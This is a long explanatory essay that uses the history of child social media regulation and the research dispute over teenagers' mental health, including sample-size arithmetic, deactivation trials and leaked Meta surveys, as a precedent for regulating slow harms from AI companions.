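# Social media rules for children as a precedent for governing AI whose harms appear slowly

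## Why slow harms are hard to regulate

Teenagers took up social media quickly. Facebook opened in 2004, and by 2010 some 73% of online Americans aged 12 to 17 used a social network site, according to a Pew Research Center survey quoted in *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age* (boyd, Hargittai and colleagues, 2011). Binding rules about what these services do to their young users came more than a decade later. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect only in December 2025. In the United States, the Senate passed a bill in 2024 that Senator Richard Blumenthal called "the first major significant legislation in almost three decades" (IAPP, *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act clears US Senate*), but it did not become law.

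Some AI products are now spreading in much the same way. AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, have tens of millions of users. A small share of those users show signs of growing loneliness and less contact with other people, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Governments again have to decide whether to act before anyone can say how large the effect is. Social media is the obvious precedent, and how much governments can learn from it depends on why the rules came so late.

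### Harm without an incident

Slow harms are hard to regulate partly because they build up over years in small amounts across many people, so no single event reveals them. An accident, by contrast, has a date and a victim, and after a boiler explodes, investigators can find the faulty valve. *Regulation Works*, an online essay on how industries respond to safety rules, uses leaded petrol as its standard example of a slow harm. Leaded petrol lowered the IQs of a generation of children, though no single tank of fuel measurably harmed anyone.

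Thalidomide, by comparison, led to a new law five years after its first approval. West Germany approved the sedative in 1957, and doctors prescribed it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By 1961 a German paediatrician and an Australian obstetrician had independently linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. At least 10,000 children suffered such injuries. In 1962 the US Congress responded with a law that required companies to show that a drug works before selling it, which put the burden of proof on the seller.

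Tobacco, often cited as the model of a slow harm, took far longer. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their study of smoking and lung cancer in 1950, and 46 American states reached their settlement with the four largest cigarette makers in 1998. But tobacco is an awkward precedent, because the evidence against it was strong early on. People with lung cancer smoked at much higher rates than people without it, so Doll and Hill could make their case with hundreds of patients. The industry then spent decades paying to cast doubt on the evidence. When the harm to each person is small, even researchers with no industry money may disagree for years. *Regulation Works* groups depression from social media with the harms of lead and cigarettes, but researchers still dispute whether social media causes depression.

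### What it takes to detect a small effect

Some arithmetic shows how a harm can be too small for most studies to find and still large enough to matter. Suppose that a product worsens teenagers' scores on a depression questionnaire by 0.05 standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how much people vary, and the size of a difference between groups, in these units, is the effect size. On an IQ test, where one SD is 15 points, 0.05 SD would be three quarters of a point. No parent or teacher would notice it in one child. (The figure is an assumption for the sake of the example and makes no claim about social media.)

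To find the difference, researchers compare users of the product with a comparison group, people who do not use it and whose scores show what would have happened without it. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² ÷ d²

where

- **d** is the effect size they want to be able to detect, here 0.05;
- **z₁** limits false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a product that did nothing would still produce a "significant" difference in one study out of twenty. This fixes z₁ at 1.96, because 5% of a normal distribution (the bell curve) lies more than 1.96 SD from its centre, counting both ends;
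- **z₂** limits misses. A study with 80% power picks up a real effect of size d four times out of five. This fixes z₂ at 0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies below that point;
- **2** is there because chance affects the averages of both groups, and the two variances add.

So n = 2 × 2.80² ÷ 0.05², or about 6,300 people in each group. Even a study with 1,000 people in each group would have only about a 20% chance of finding the effect. About four in five such studies would find no significant difference, and a company could truthfully cite every one of them.

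Suppose doctors treat a score 2 SD worse than average as a sign of serious trouble. In a normal distribution, 2.28% of people are beyond that line. If everyone's score in the population worsens by the same 0.05 SD, the line is only 1.95 SD from the new average, and about 2.56% are beyond it. In a population of 10 million children, that is about 28,000 more whose scores signal serious trouble.

| Effect size (SD) | People needed in each group | Additional children beyond the 2 SD line, per 10 million |
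|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 441,000 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 132,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 28,000 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 5,500 |

Reducing the effect from 0.05 to 0.01 SD cuts the number of additional children to about a fifth but multiplies the required sample by 25, because the formula squares d. This is a particular problem for harms that accumulate. If the 0.05 SD built up evenly over five years, researchers who studied only the first year would be looking for an effect of 0.01 SD.

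The figure of 28,000 assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the product shifts every child by the same amount. The second assumption is probably false for most products. Suppose instead that one child in twenty gets worse by a full SD and the other nineteen do not change. The average shift is still 0.05 SD, but if the affected children are otherwise typical, about 68,000 more of them end up beyond the line. If they were all doing very well to begin with, hardly any do. Researchers who measure only the average shift cannot distinguish these cases. They could count the children beyond the line directly, but they would need about 46,000 children in each group to detect a rise from 2.28% to 2.56%.

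Samples of these sizes are feasible, since some national surveys are larger. The comparison group is a bigger problem. The formula assumes that the two groups differ only in their use of the product, which requires random assignment. Pew found that 82% of online 13-year-olds used a social network site by 2011. The 18% who did not probably differed from the rest in many other ways, such as how strict their parents were or how many friends they had. Any one of those differences could easily produce a gap of 0.05 SD between the groups. A larger sample would measure the gap more precisely but would not show how much of it the product caused.

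### Acting early and acting late

The product keeps spreading while researchers look for better data. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem, now called the control dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society could easily change a technology but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018).

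The two halves of the dilemma have a common cause. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that the effects of a technology become visible only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into their social and economic lives. The same steps make it hard to change. A service with 5,000 teenage users could rebuild its feed next week with few objections, but it has too few users to fill even one arm of the study above. By the time it has 100 million users, it has more than enough for the study, but friendships, school clubs and advertising budgets depend on it.

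It is unclear how far the dilemma applies to software. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), Liebert and Schmidt identify three assumptions behind it, about timing, knowledge and who has the power to steer technology, and they doubt all three. Collingridge was especially wary of technologies that come in a few very large units and rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. The owner of a social media feed, by contrast, can switch off autoplay for every user in an afternoon. Change becomes harder over time mostly because users form habits and the company comes to rely on the revenue. Controlling a feed late is therefore more a political problem than an engineering one, and perhaps a less hopeless one. Collingridge thought governments could still act despite the dilemma, and he recommended keeping several options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus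 and Stirling complain that later writers cite this advice much less than the dilemma itself.

Environmental law has an older answer to uncertainty, the precautionary principle. The usual reference is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, states facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment. GDRC's *The Rio Declaration*, an online commentary, describes this as the first time the idea entered a global agreement.

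The wording is more modest than its reputation suggests. It removes one excuse for delay, but it does not specify which measure a government should take or require companies to prove that a product is safe. It also sets two conditions that are hard to apply to a slow harm. The first is that the damage has to be serious, and a shift of 0.05 SD is trivial for almost every child but serious for a health ministry that has to treat 28,000 more of them. The second is that the measure has to be cost-effective, which nobody can work out without some idea of how large the harm is. Restrictions can do damage too, because a rule that keeps teenagers off a service also keeps them from any help they would have found there. Someone who takes precaution seriously therefore has to count the uncertain harms of restricting a service as well as those of leaving it alone.

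In AI policy, the same problem is called the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio and colleagues describe it, AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early risk "ineffective or even harmful interventions", and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The first edition of the review, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), added that waiting could make it impossible to limit the damage, for instance if capabilities advanced suddenly. In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI likewise warned that governments may get clear evidence only after they have lost the chance to use it.

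Collingridge's early regulator lacks the knowledge to justify a rule, whereas the early regulator in the evidence dilemma may go ahead and pass a bad one. Bengio and colleagues warn that ineffective rules can become entrenched just as products can. The example of a sudden leap also fits slow harms poorly. When a harm is slow, waiting one more year rarely rules out a remedy, but it adds another year of harm. With AI, waiting for better evidence has a further drawback, since a careful study of several years will describe a chatbot that its maker replaced long ago.

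*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demands for more evidence are often self-interested. Opponents of regulation made the same demands about tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 to protect their industries. The paper also argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, and that the first aim of regulation should therefore be to produce evidence. This proposal seems right for any slow harm, because a study of 12,600 people usually takes deliberate effort. The historical parallel is weaker, because the case against cigarettes was already strong by 1965.

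### How 13 became the age limit

The United States legislated early. Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998, and it took effect in April 2000, four years before Facebook launched. COPPA is a privacy law, and mental health played no part in it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had surveyed more than 200 children's websites and found that very few posted a privacy policy or asked parents before collecting a child's personal information. COPPA made websites get a parent's consent before collecting this information from children under 13, which is why most social media services set a minimum age of 13.

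The age limit of 13 came out of a political bargain, which Jargon describes in *How 13 Became the Internet's Age of Adulthood*, a Wall Street Journal article of June 2019. Edward Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives, first wrote a bill that defined a child as anyone under 16. E-commerce companies objected because they did not want to lose a lucrative market. Civil liberties groups sided with them because teenagers who needed a parent's permission might lose access to information about birth control or abortion, or to help with an abusive relationship. Regulators already had a rule of thumb from the 1970s, "under 12", for marketing to children, supported by research that children of 8 to 12 can tell advertising from other content. It is unclear how legislators got from there to 13, according to boyd and colleagues. "It was too young and I knew it was too young then," Markey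 told Jargon. An age limit with roots in research on advertising thus came to determine when children could join a social network, a use that nobody was considering in 1998.

COPPA applies to a website if the site targets children under 13 or if its operator has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. The law had some success with sites aimed at children. Services such as Club Penguin and Neopets limited their features or set up ways for parents to consent, often with a credit card, and a study one year after the law's enactment found that websites were collecting much less data about children.

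Parental consent costs money and puts users off, so most general-audience services banned under-13s in their terms of service and asked new users for a date of birth. A child could still open an account by entering a false date, and the company then had no actual knowledge of a child on its service and no duty under COPPA. The law thus rewarded companies for not finding out which users were children. The Benton Institute's *Where 20 years of child online protection law went wrong* describes how some companies used the tactic of not asking for age at all.

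Many children got around the age limit. In Pew's 2011 survey, 45% of online 12-year-olds used a social network site, and 44% of online teenagers admitted to having lied about their age to get into a website or open an account. boyd and colleagues surveyed 1,007 parents of children aged 10 to 14 and found that parents often knew about the lie and helped with it. In that survey, 55% of 12-year-olds and 32% of 11-year-olds had Facebook accounts, according to a summary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2011). Few parents realised that the limit had anything to do with privacy. They thought it was a judgement about maturity, like a film rating, and felt free to decide that their own child was mature enough.

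The false birthdays also caused harm later. A ten-year-old who signs up as 13 is listed as 18 at age 15, so any protection the service gives minors ends three years too soon. boyd and colleagues concluded that COPPA, as companies chose to apply it, might meet none of its goals for these sites, because the companies still collected children's data and parents had no honest way to take part in the decision.

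COPPA illustrates both halves of the evidence dilemma on a small scale. Congress acted while the commercial internet was young and easy to shape, but it could not have known what it would need to regulate. The age limit it chose then proved very hard to raise. Jim Steyer, the head of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, pushed for a higher age when the FTC updated the rule in 2013, and failed. When Markey and a Republican colleague proposed extending the law to 15-year-olds in 2019, Stephen Balkam of the Family Online Safety Institute wondered how anyone would get a 14-year-old to leave social media until a parent gave verifiable permission.

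The FTC's latest amendments to its COPPA rule, in full effect since 22 April 2026, still protect only children under 13 and keep the actual knowledge test (Dupree and Bates, *COPPA's Amended Rule Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026). In March 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a bill to extend COPPA's restrictions to teenagers up to 16 (The Washington Times, 2026). The House passed its own version in June, in a package that lacks the duty of care senators call essential (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). The chambers were still pursuing separate bills in August, when a Senate committee advanced its own Kids Online Safety Act (Campbell, *Senate advances the latest Kids Online Safety Act out of committee*, 2026).

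## The research dispute over social media and teenagers' mental health

Researchers disagree about whether social media does slow harm, that is, whether ordinary use over months and years makes teenagers more depressed and anxious. Other harms have identifiable victims and dates, as when strangers proposition teenagers, classmates bully them or dealers sell them drugs. Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, say they know of no researcher who denies that millions of adolescents experience such harms every year.

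Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, and Jean Twenge, a psychologist who studies differences between generations, think social media played a large part in the rise in depression among young people that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s. Three other psychologists, Candice Odgers, Andrew Przybylski and Christopher Ferguson, think the evidence for this is weak. The dispute is difficult partly because it involves two questions, which Haidt and his co-author Zachary Rausch treat separately: whether the products are safe for the teenagers who use them now, and whether their spread caused the rise in the 2010s. A product could harm teenagers and still have caused little of the rise.

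### What would count as proof

The ideal experiment would keep social media out of a random half of a few hundred towns for ten years, then compare the children's mental health across the two groups. Nobody could run it, so researchers use other designs, each of which leaves part of the question unanswered.

The cheapest design is a survey that asks teenagers how much they use social media and how they feel. Heavy users usually report worse mental health. But the cause could run the other way (reverse causation), because an unhappy teenager may reach for the phone more often. A third factor could also cause both. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) give the example of a break-up, which can leave a student sadder and with more free time to spend online. Researchers usually adjust for income, sex and other background facts, but it is unclear how well that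 works. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) applied standard non-experimental methods to data from their own experiment and got answers that were wrong in unpredictable directions.

Surveys also rely on teenagers' own estimates of how much they use technology. Amy Orben, a psychologist who has worked with Przybylski, compared several ways of measuring technology use and found that they agreed poorly. In the *Discussion* chapter of her thesis, she reports that wellbeing correlated most negatively with the measure most studies use, which asks people to recall their use afterwards. Perhaps teenagers who feel bad about themselves also feel that they are on their phones too much.

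Random assignment avoids most of this, because chance, not unhappiness, decides who gives up Instagram. But the trial measures what happens when one person leaves and everyone else stays. Social media has strong network effects, meaning that its value to each user depends on who else uses it. A girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who still arrange everything online, whereas if her whole school quit, they would arrange it some other way. Her experience is therefore a poor guide to a world without social media. She may well do worse than she would in that world, in which case trials understate the harm.

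The products also keep changing. Facebook had no news feed when it first spread through American colleges, so a ten-year experiment started then would have ended with participants using a different product.

### Large surveys and the choice of analysis

In 2017 Twenge and colleagues used two large national surveys to link the rise in depressive symptoms among American teenagers to time spent on screens. Orben was sceptical because such surveys contain dozens of questions, and researchers have to choose which answers count as wellbeing, which count as technology use, and what to adjust for. With so many choices and so many teenagers, they can easily find a link that is statistically significant but very small.

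Orben and Przybylski responded in 2019 by running the analysis in every way they could defend and reporting all the results, a method called specification curve analysis. *Improving Transparency*, Orben's thesis chapter on this work, covers 355,358 adolescents in the two American surveys and in the Millennium Cohort Study, which follows British children born around 2000. The British data alone allowed about 604 million defensible analyses, so Orben ran a selection of 20,004.

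The median association between technology use and wellbeing was −0.035 in one American survey, −0.005 in the other and −0.032 in the British study. A figure of −0.035 means that teenagers whose use was one standard deviation above average scored 0.035 standard deviations lower on wellbeing. For social media alone, the medians were −0.031 in the American survey that asked about it separately and −0.056 in the British study. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing, a share that Orben judged probably too small to justify a change in policy.

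The results depended a good deal on the choice of analysis. In the British data, the median association was −0.068 before adjusting for family background and −0.005 after. The association nearly disappeared when parents rated their children's wellbeing instead of the teenagers rating their own. Orben's adjustments included how close teenagers were to their parents, so if social media damages that closeness, the adjusted figure leaves out part of the harm.

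Haidt and Rausch instead object that such averages combine television with Instagram, boys with girls, and general life satisfaction with depression. They cite a 2022 meta-analysis by Jeff Hancock and colleagues, which pooled the results of 226 studies. Social media use had a correlation of 0.01 with overall wellbeing, but 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety. They also cite Kelly and colleagues (2019), who used the same British cohort as Orben. Among 10,904 children aged 14, those who spent five or more hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one.

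A doubled risk and 0.4% of the variation are closer than they sound. If 10% of light users are past the threshold for depression, and heavy users spend 2.5 standard deviations (SD) more hours on social media, then a correlation of 0.056 means that heavy users score 0.14 SD worse on average and about 13% of them are past the threshold. With a correlation of 0.13, about 17% are, which is most of the way to a doubling. The size of the association therefore depends a lot on whether one measures general wellbeing or depression. Haidt and Rausch seem right that depression is the outcome people are worried about, but their correlations do not establish the direction of causation.

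Studies that follow the same teenagers over time offer some evidence of whether social media use or poor mental health comes first. Odgers wrote in *Nature* in 2024 that when such studies find a link, it is because young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more or differently. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited do not support this, and that newer ones suggest the opposite. In a sample of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, heavy use predicted later symptoms of depression and anxiety. In the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, a large American cohort, increases in social media use came before increases in depression, and another team found that earlier disorders did not predict later use. Haidt and Rausch concede that some studies find that social media use and mental health affect each other.

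Knowing whether social media use or poor mental health came first makes reverse causation less likely, but it does not rule out a third factor causing both. For example, a falling-out with friends could send a teenager to her phone in March and into depression by June. A bigger sample does not rule this out either, so size alone cannot make the two new studies that Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) presents as a defeat for Haidt settle the dispute.

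### Experiments that pay people to leave

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and other economists ran the best-known early trial, published in 2020. They recruited people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to leave it for a month, then paid a random subset to do so. Those who left reported better wellbeing, and people who had felt worse at the start improved more.

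The same two economists then helped to lead a much larger version with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, before the 2020 US presidential election. Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults. They offered a randomly chosen 27% $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone felt part of the same study. The researchers used Meta's logs to check who had complied, and the outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

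At the end, participants rated how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations (SD), and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the many other outcomes they had tested. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the improvement was equivalent to 3.8% of people moving from feeling happy "sometimes" to "often". By comparison, the average psychological therapy or exercise programme in trials improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD.

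An effect of 0.060 SD is close to the 0.05 SD in the earlier sample-size example. No previous trial was big enough to reliably detect an effect that small, and the largest had 1,955 participants.

Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 SD, while no other group of Instagram users showed a clear change. This fits critics' long-standing worry about young women and Instagram, but the researchers had not planned the comparison, so it needs to be replicated. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 the most, which theories of teenage depression would not predict.

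Tracking software on some participants' phones showed that people who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps, while people who left Facebook spent about three quarters of it on other apps. The trial therefore compared Instagram with whatever replaced it, such as TikTok or YouTube, and may have missed any harm that these apps share.

Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found that cutting back reduced depression by 0.25 SD, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.41. Burnell and colleagues (2025) pooled 32 trials with 5,544 participants and found improvements of 0.19 SD in depression and 0.28 SD in anxiety. Haidt and Rausch call their meta-analysis one of the most rigorous.

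Ferguson's own meta-analysis of 27 studies, also from 2025, found an average effect of 0.088 SD, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Critics who reanalysed his data found that breaks of less than a week made people feel worse, by 0.175 SD, while longer breaks made them feel better, by 0.156 SD. Haidt and Rausch attribute the early decline to withdrawal. That is plausible, but the critics split the data after seeing it, and Orben had warned about this kind of freedom in analysis when Twenge's side had the positive results. Ferguson maintains his position in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn't Improve Mental Health* (2026), where he puts the value of social media time for predicting young people's mental health at "basically zero" once researchers account for personality, family and school. He argues that even research on violent video games had a stronger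 start, because most studies seemed for a time to support a link with aggression, until newer ones with methods registered in advance failed to find it. In his account, research on social media never had findings that consistent.

Publication bias may help explain why small trials find three or four times the effect of the large one. The 32 trials in Burnell's meta-analysis averaged 173 people, or about 87 in each group. By the sample-size formula, a trial of that size can reliably detect only effects of 0.42 SD or more. If journals prefer significant results, the small trials that get published will tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the effect. May and colleagues adjusted for this bias and still found an effect of 0.25 SD, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

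Participants also know that they have given something up and can guess what the researchers hope to hear. This is a particular problem for studies with no randomised comparison group. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* (Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues, 2025), one such study, found that depression symptoms among 373 young adults fell by 24.8% after a week's break. It may also matter that some trials ask people to cut back on all social media rather than one platform. In one that Haidt and Rausch cite, 220 distressed young people aged 17 to 25 either cut down to an hour a day for three weeks or carried on as usual. Those who cut down became less depressed and anxious and slept better.

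The difference between an effect of 0.22 SD and one of 0.060 SD matters for policy. Haidt and Rausch calculate that if cutting back on social media for two weeks improved young adults' wellbeing by 0.22 SD, the share with clinical depression would fall by about a third. They use a wellbeing scale with an average of 51 and an SD of 7, and count scores below 41 as probable depression. The same calculation with 0.060 SD gives a fall of about 11%. Even the smaller fall would mean many fewer people with depression, though both figures assume that everyone improves equally and that the improvement lasts.

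### Whole campuses and whole countries

Haidt responds to the small effects found in trials mainly by arguing that trials of individuals cannot capture what happened to a whole generation at once. He and Rausch argue that when teenage social life moved online, friends spent less time together in person, and that this affected even the minority who never opened an account.

Some evidence suggests that young people feel trapped on social media. In 2023 Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked US college students how much money they would need to give up an app for a month. The average was $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students on campus would quit too, students would on average have paid for it to happen. The study measured what students want, not their mental health.

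Braghieri and colleagues came closest to the ideal experiment by using a natural experiment, which relies on an accident of timing or place instead of random assignment. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and then admitted other colleges in batches until September 2006, when it let in the general public. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges had 86 users for every 100 undergraduates. The researchers worked out when Facebook had reached each of 775 colleges, partly from archived copies of its front page, and matched the dates to more than 430,000 responses to a national survey of student health between 2000 and 2008.

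Braghieri and colleagues then compared changes in students' distress at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that had not. Suppose distress rises by 0.10 SD between two surveys at colleges that got Facebook in the meantime, and by 0.02 SD at the others. The first group's rise could have many causes, but most of them, such as a bad job market, would also affect the second group. The difference of 0.08 SD is the estimate of Facebook's effect. (These figures are invented, and the actual analysis has many more groups and dates.) The method works only if the colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. This assumption is open to question because selective colleges got Facebook first and their students already had worse mental health. They tested the assumption in several ways, and their result held up.

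Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect of losing a job. They estimate that this corresponds to a rise in depression from 25% to 27% of students. The effect was strongest among students whose sex, age and other fixed traits already put them at risk. It was also stronger among those who lived off campus or belonged to no fraternity or sorority. After Facebook arrived, students came to believe that their peers drank more. Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook made it easier for students to compare their lives unfavourably with other people's.

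This estimate covers a whole community, so it includes the group effects that individual trials miss. It is larger than the 0.060 SD from the 2020 trial, but not by much. The comparison is rough, since the two studies differ in their products, ages and questions, but it gives little support to the idea that group effects are many times larger than individual ones. The main difficulty is that using the early Facebook site was a different activity from a 14-year-old's use of TikTok. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, points out that the site had profiles and friends but no feed of content and no general photo sharing.

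Other researchers have used the arrival of fast internet in the same way. Haidt and Rausch cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States that all found young people's mental health got worse where broadband arrived, most of all among girls and young women. The one study they found with the opposite result covered American broadband between 2000 and 2008 and attributed the improvement to better local economies. Broadband brings games, pornography and jobs as well as Instagram, so these studies are better evidence about the internet as a whole than about social media.

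International evidence is mixed too. Between 2012 and 2018, loneliness at school rose in 34 of 35 countries with data, which fits Haidt's account of a change that happened everywhere at once. But the Wellbeing Research Centre (2026) at Oxford reports that young people's wellbeing fell most in English-speaking countries, although young people elsewhere use social media about as much. The Happier Lives Institute (2026) adds that higher social media use in the United States seems to explain only a little of its difference from Britain.

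The Thinkable Review and Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, object to arguing from graphs of the 2010s at all, because these often leave out earlier decades when symptoms also rose and fell. Haidt and Rausch accept that the historical question is harder than the safety question. They regard the safety question as settled, but call their answer to the historical one "highly plausible".

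### Two official reviews and the burden of proof

Official bodies have taken positions between the two camps. The US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned in a 2023 advisory of a "profound risk" to young people's mental health. He drew on the Facebook campus study and on cohort studies in which heavy users had twice the risk of later depression. He acknowledged that social media also helps some young people, but said nobody could yet call it safe enough for children. In 2024 he asked for warning labels.

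A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the literature at about the same time. It concluded that research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population, though it accepted that some young people come to harm. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, cited the review when he defended his company before the Senate in 2024. Haidt and Rausch object that the review relied heavily on Hancock's blended correlation of 0.01.

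The two conclusions are compatible. Murthy asked whether anyone had shown that the products were safe, and the committee asked whether anyone had shown that they were harmful. The evidence is uncertain enough that the answer to both can be no, so what a government does next depends on where it places the burden of proof. The choice of sources also matters. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent expert reports on the subject and found that they shared less than 1% of their sources. Przybylski is a party to the dispute, but others can easily check the figure by counting the shared sources.

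Haidt and Rausch argue for the standard of a civil trial, under which harm only has to be more likely than not. They reason that children would only have to wait until 16 for an account if they are wrong, while millions of children would suffer if their critics are. This argument assumes that children lose little by waiting. In the Pew survey they cite, 52% of teenagers said that social media makes them feel more accepted or gives them people who will support them in hard times. Haidt and Rausch answer that many teenagers would name benefits of alcohol too. That is a fair reply on whether social media is safe, but it does not show that children lose little by waiting.

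### The state of the evidence in late 2026

| Study | People | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | 19,857 adult Facebook users | Five more weeks off Facebook than the comparison group | 0.060 SD better mood |
| Allcott and colleagues | 15,585 adult Instagram users | Five more weeks off Instagram than the comparison group | 0.041 SD better mood |
| May and colleagues | 1,491 people in ten trials | Less social media or none | 0.25 SD less depression |
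| Braghieri and colleagues | Students, over 430,000 survey responses | Facebook's arrival on campus | 0.085 SD worse mental health |

Heavy social media use probably does the average teenager a small amount of harm, perhaps between 0.05 and 0.2 SD. This estimate is partly a guess, because the best studies are of adults and college students. Relatively few trials have included anyone under 18, according to *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health, sleep, physical activity*, the protocol for a new trial. Haidt and Rausch think that brief trials on students could greatly understate the effect of several years of use during puberty. They may be right, but a lack of data on younger teenagers is not evidence that the effect on them is larger. Distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. An effect at the upper end of the range could account for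 a good part of that trend, but one at the lower end could not.

The evidence of harm is stronger for some groups. In studies that go beyond correlation, young women on Instagram, students already at risk of mental illness and young people already in distress did worse with social media or better without it. Age may also matter. Haidt and Rausch cite an analysis that found the strongest link between social media use and poor mental health at ages 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. In *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health*, Gilbert (2026) describes research suggesting that parents, schools and the age of first use may matter as much as limits on access. In the 47-country data summarised in CommBox's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), the gap in life satisfaction between pupils with a strong and a weak sense of belonging at school was six times the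 gap between light and heavy users of social media, though both gaps are correlational.

The evidence is thinnest on specific features, which are what a design rule would change. The campus study points to social comparison, and half of the teenage girls in Pew's survey said that social media hurts their sleep. Neither isolates the effect of autoplay, notifications or a recommendation algorithm. To do that, researchers would have to switch off one feature for a random group of users, which only the companies can easily do.

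This research took a long time. The study of Facebook's arrival at colleges appeared in 2022, 18 years after the first of those colleges got it. Instagram opened in 2010, and the first experiment to isolate its effect ran in 2020 and appeared in 2025. In 2026, *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a survey of 8,466 pupils aged 12 to 15 in Bradford, England, reported that contemporary evidence on how much teenagers use social media was still limited.

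Researchers are only now starting to test groups, and the new trial randomises whole groups of friends so that nobody has to quit alone. A British study will go further and use a national ban, which the government already plans to impose, as its experiment. Cardiff University's *Impact of social media restrictions on young people's mental health* (2026) calls it the largest study of its kind. More than 300,000 young people will take part, according to *UK Study to Examine Social Media Ban's Impact on Teens* (Manga, 2026).

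## Companies' internal research and the trials over harm to minors

Social media companies could study the effects of their products much better than academics could. They record what each user sees and for how long, and they can survey users inside the app and switch off a feature for a random group. Meta used all of these methods and kept much of what it learned about teenagers to itself. An employee leaked some of the results in 2021, and others became public in 2025 and 2026, when courts unsealed files that Meta had handed over to people suing it.

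### The leaked Instagram surveys

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook (now Meta), copied thousands of pages of internal documents before she left in 2021. She gave them to US regulators and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's story on teenagers, *Facebook Knows Instagram is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horowitz and Seetharaman, 2021), accused the company of publicly playing down a problem its own researchers had found.

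Most news reports repeated the figure that Instagram made about 30% of teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. The figure came from 150 respondents out of a few thousand, according to Facebook's notes on the slides, which Michigan Public (2021) examined. The researchers asked only girls who had already reported trouble with body image, so the 30% was not a share of all teenage girls. With 150 respondents, the margin of sampling error is about 7 percentage points either way. A larger problem is that the surveys had no comparison group and relied on the girls' own judgment of how Instagram had affected them. A girl who feels bad about her body cannot know how she would have felt without the app.

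Instagram's head of public policy replied on the day of the story. In *Using research to improve your experience* (Newton, 2021), she stood by the research and wrote that social media can be both good and bad for people. Meta's head of research followed with *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), and the company released two full, annotated slide decks. Its main point was that the slide in question covered 12 problems, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues, and that on all but body image, more of the girls who struggled with the problem said Instagram made it better than said it made it worse. Marginal Revolution's *More details on Instagram being underrated* (2021) quotes this point with approval.

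This reply has the same weakness as the headline it answered, because both rely on girls' own judgement to establish whether Instagram damaged their body image or eased their loneliness. Comparing the number who felt better with the number who felt worse is also a poor test of safety, since a product that helps many girls can still seriously harm a minority. The surveys are consistent with the later experiment in which young women gained the most from leaving Instagram, but on their own they are weak evidence about cause.

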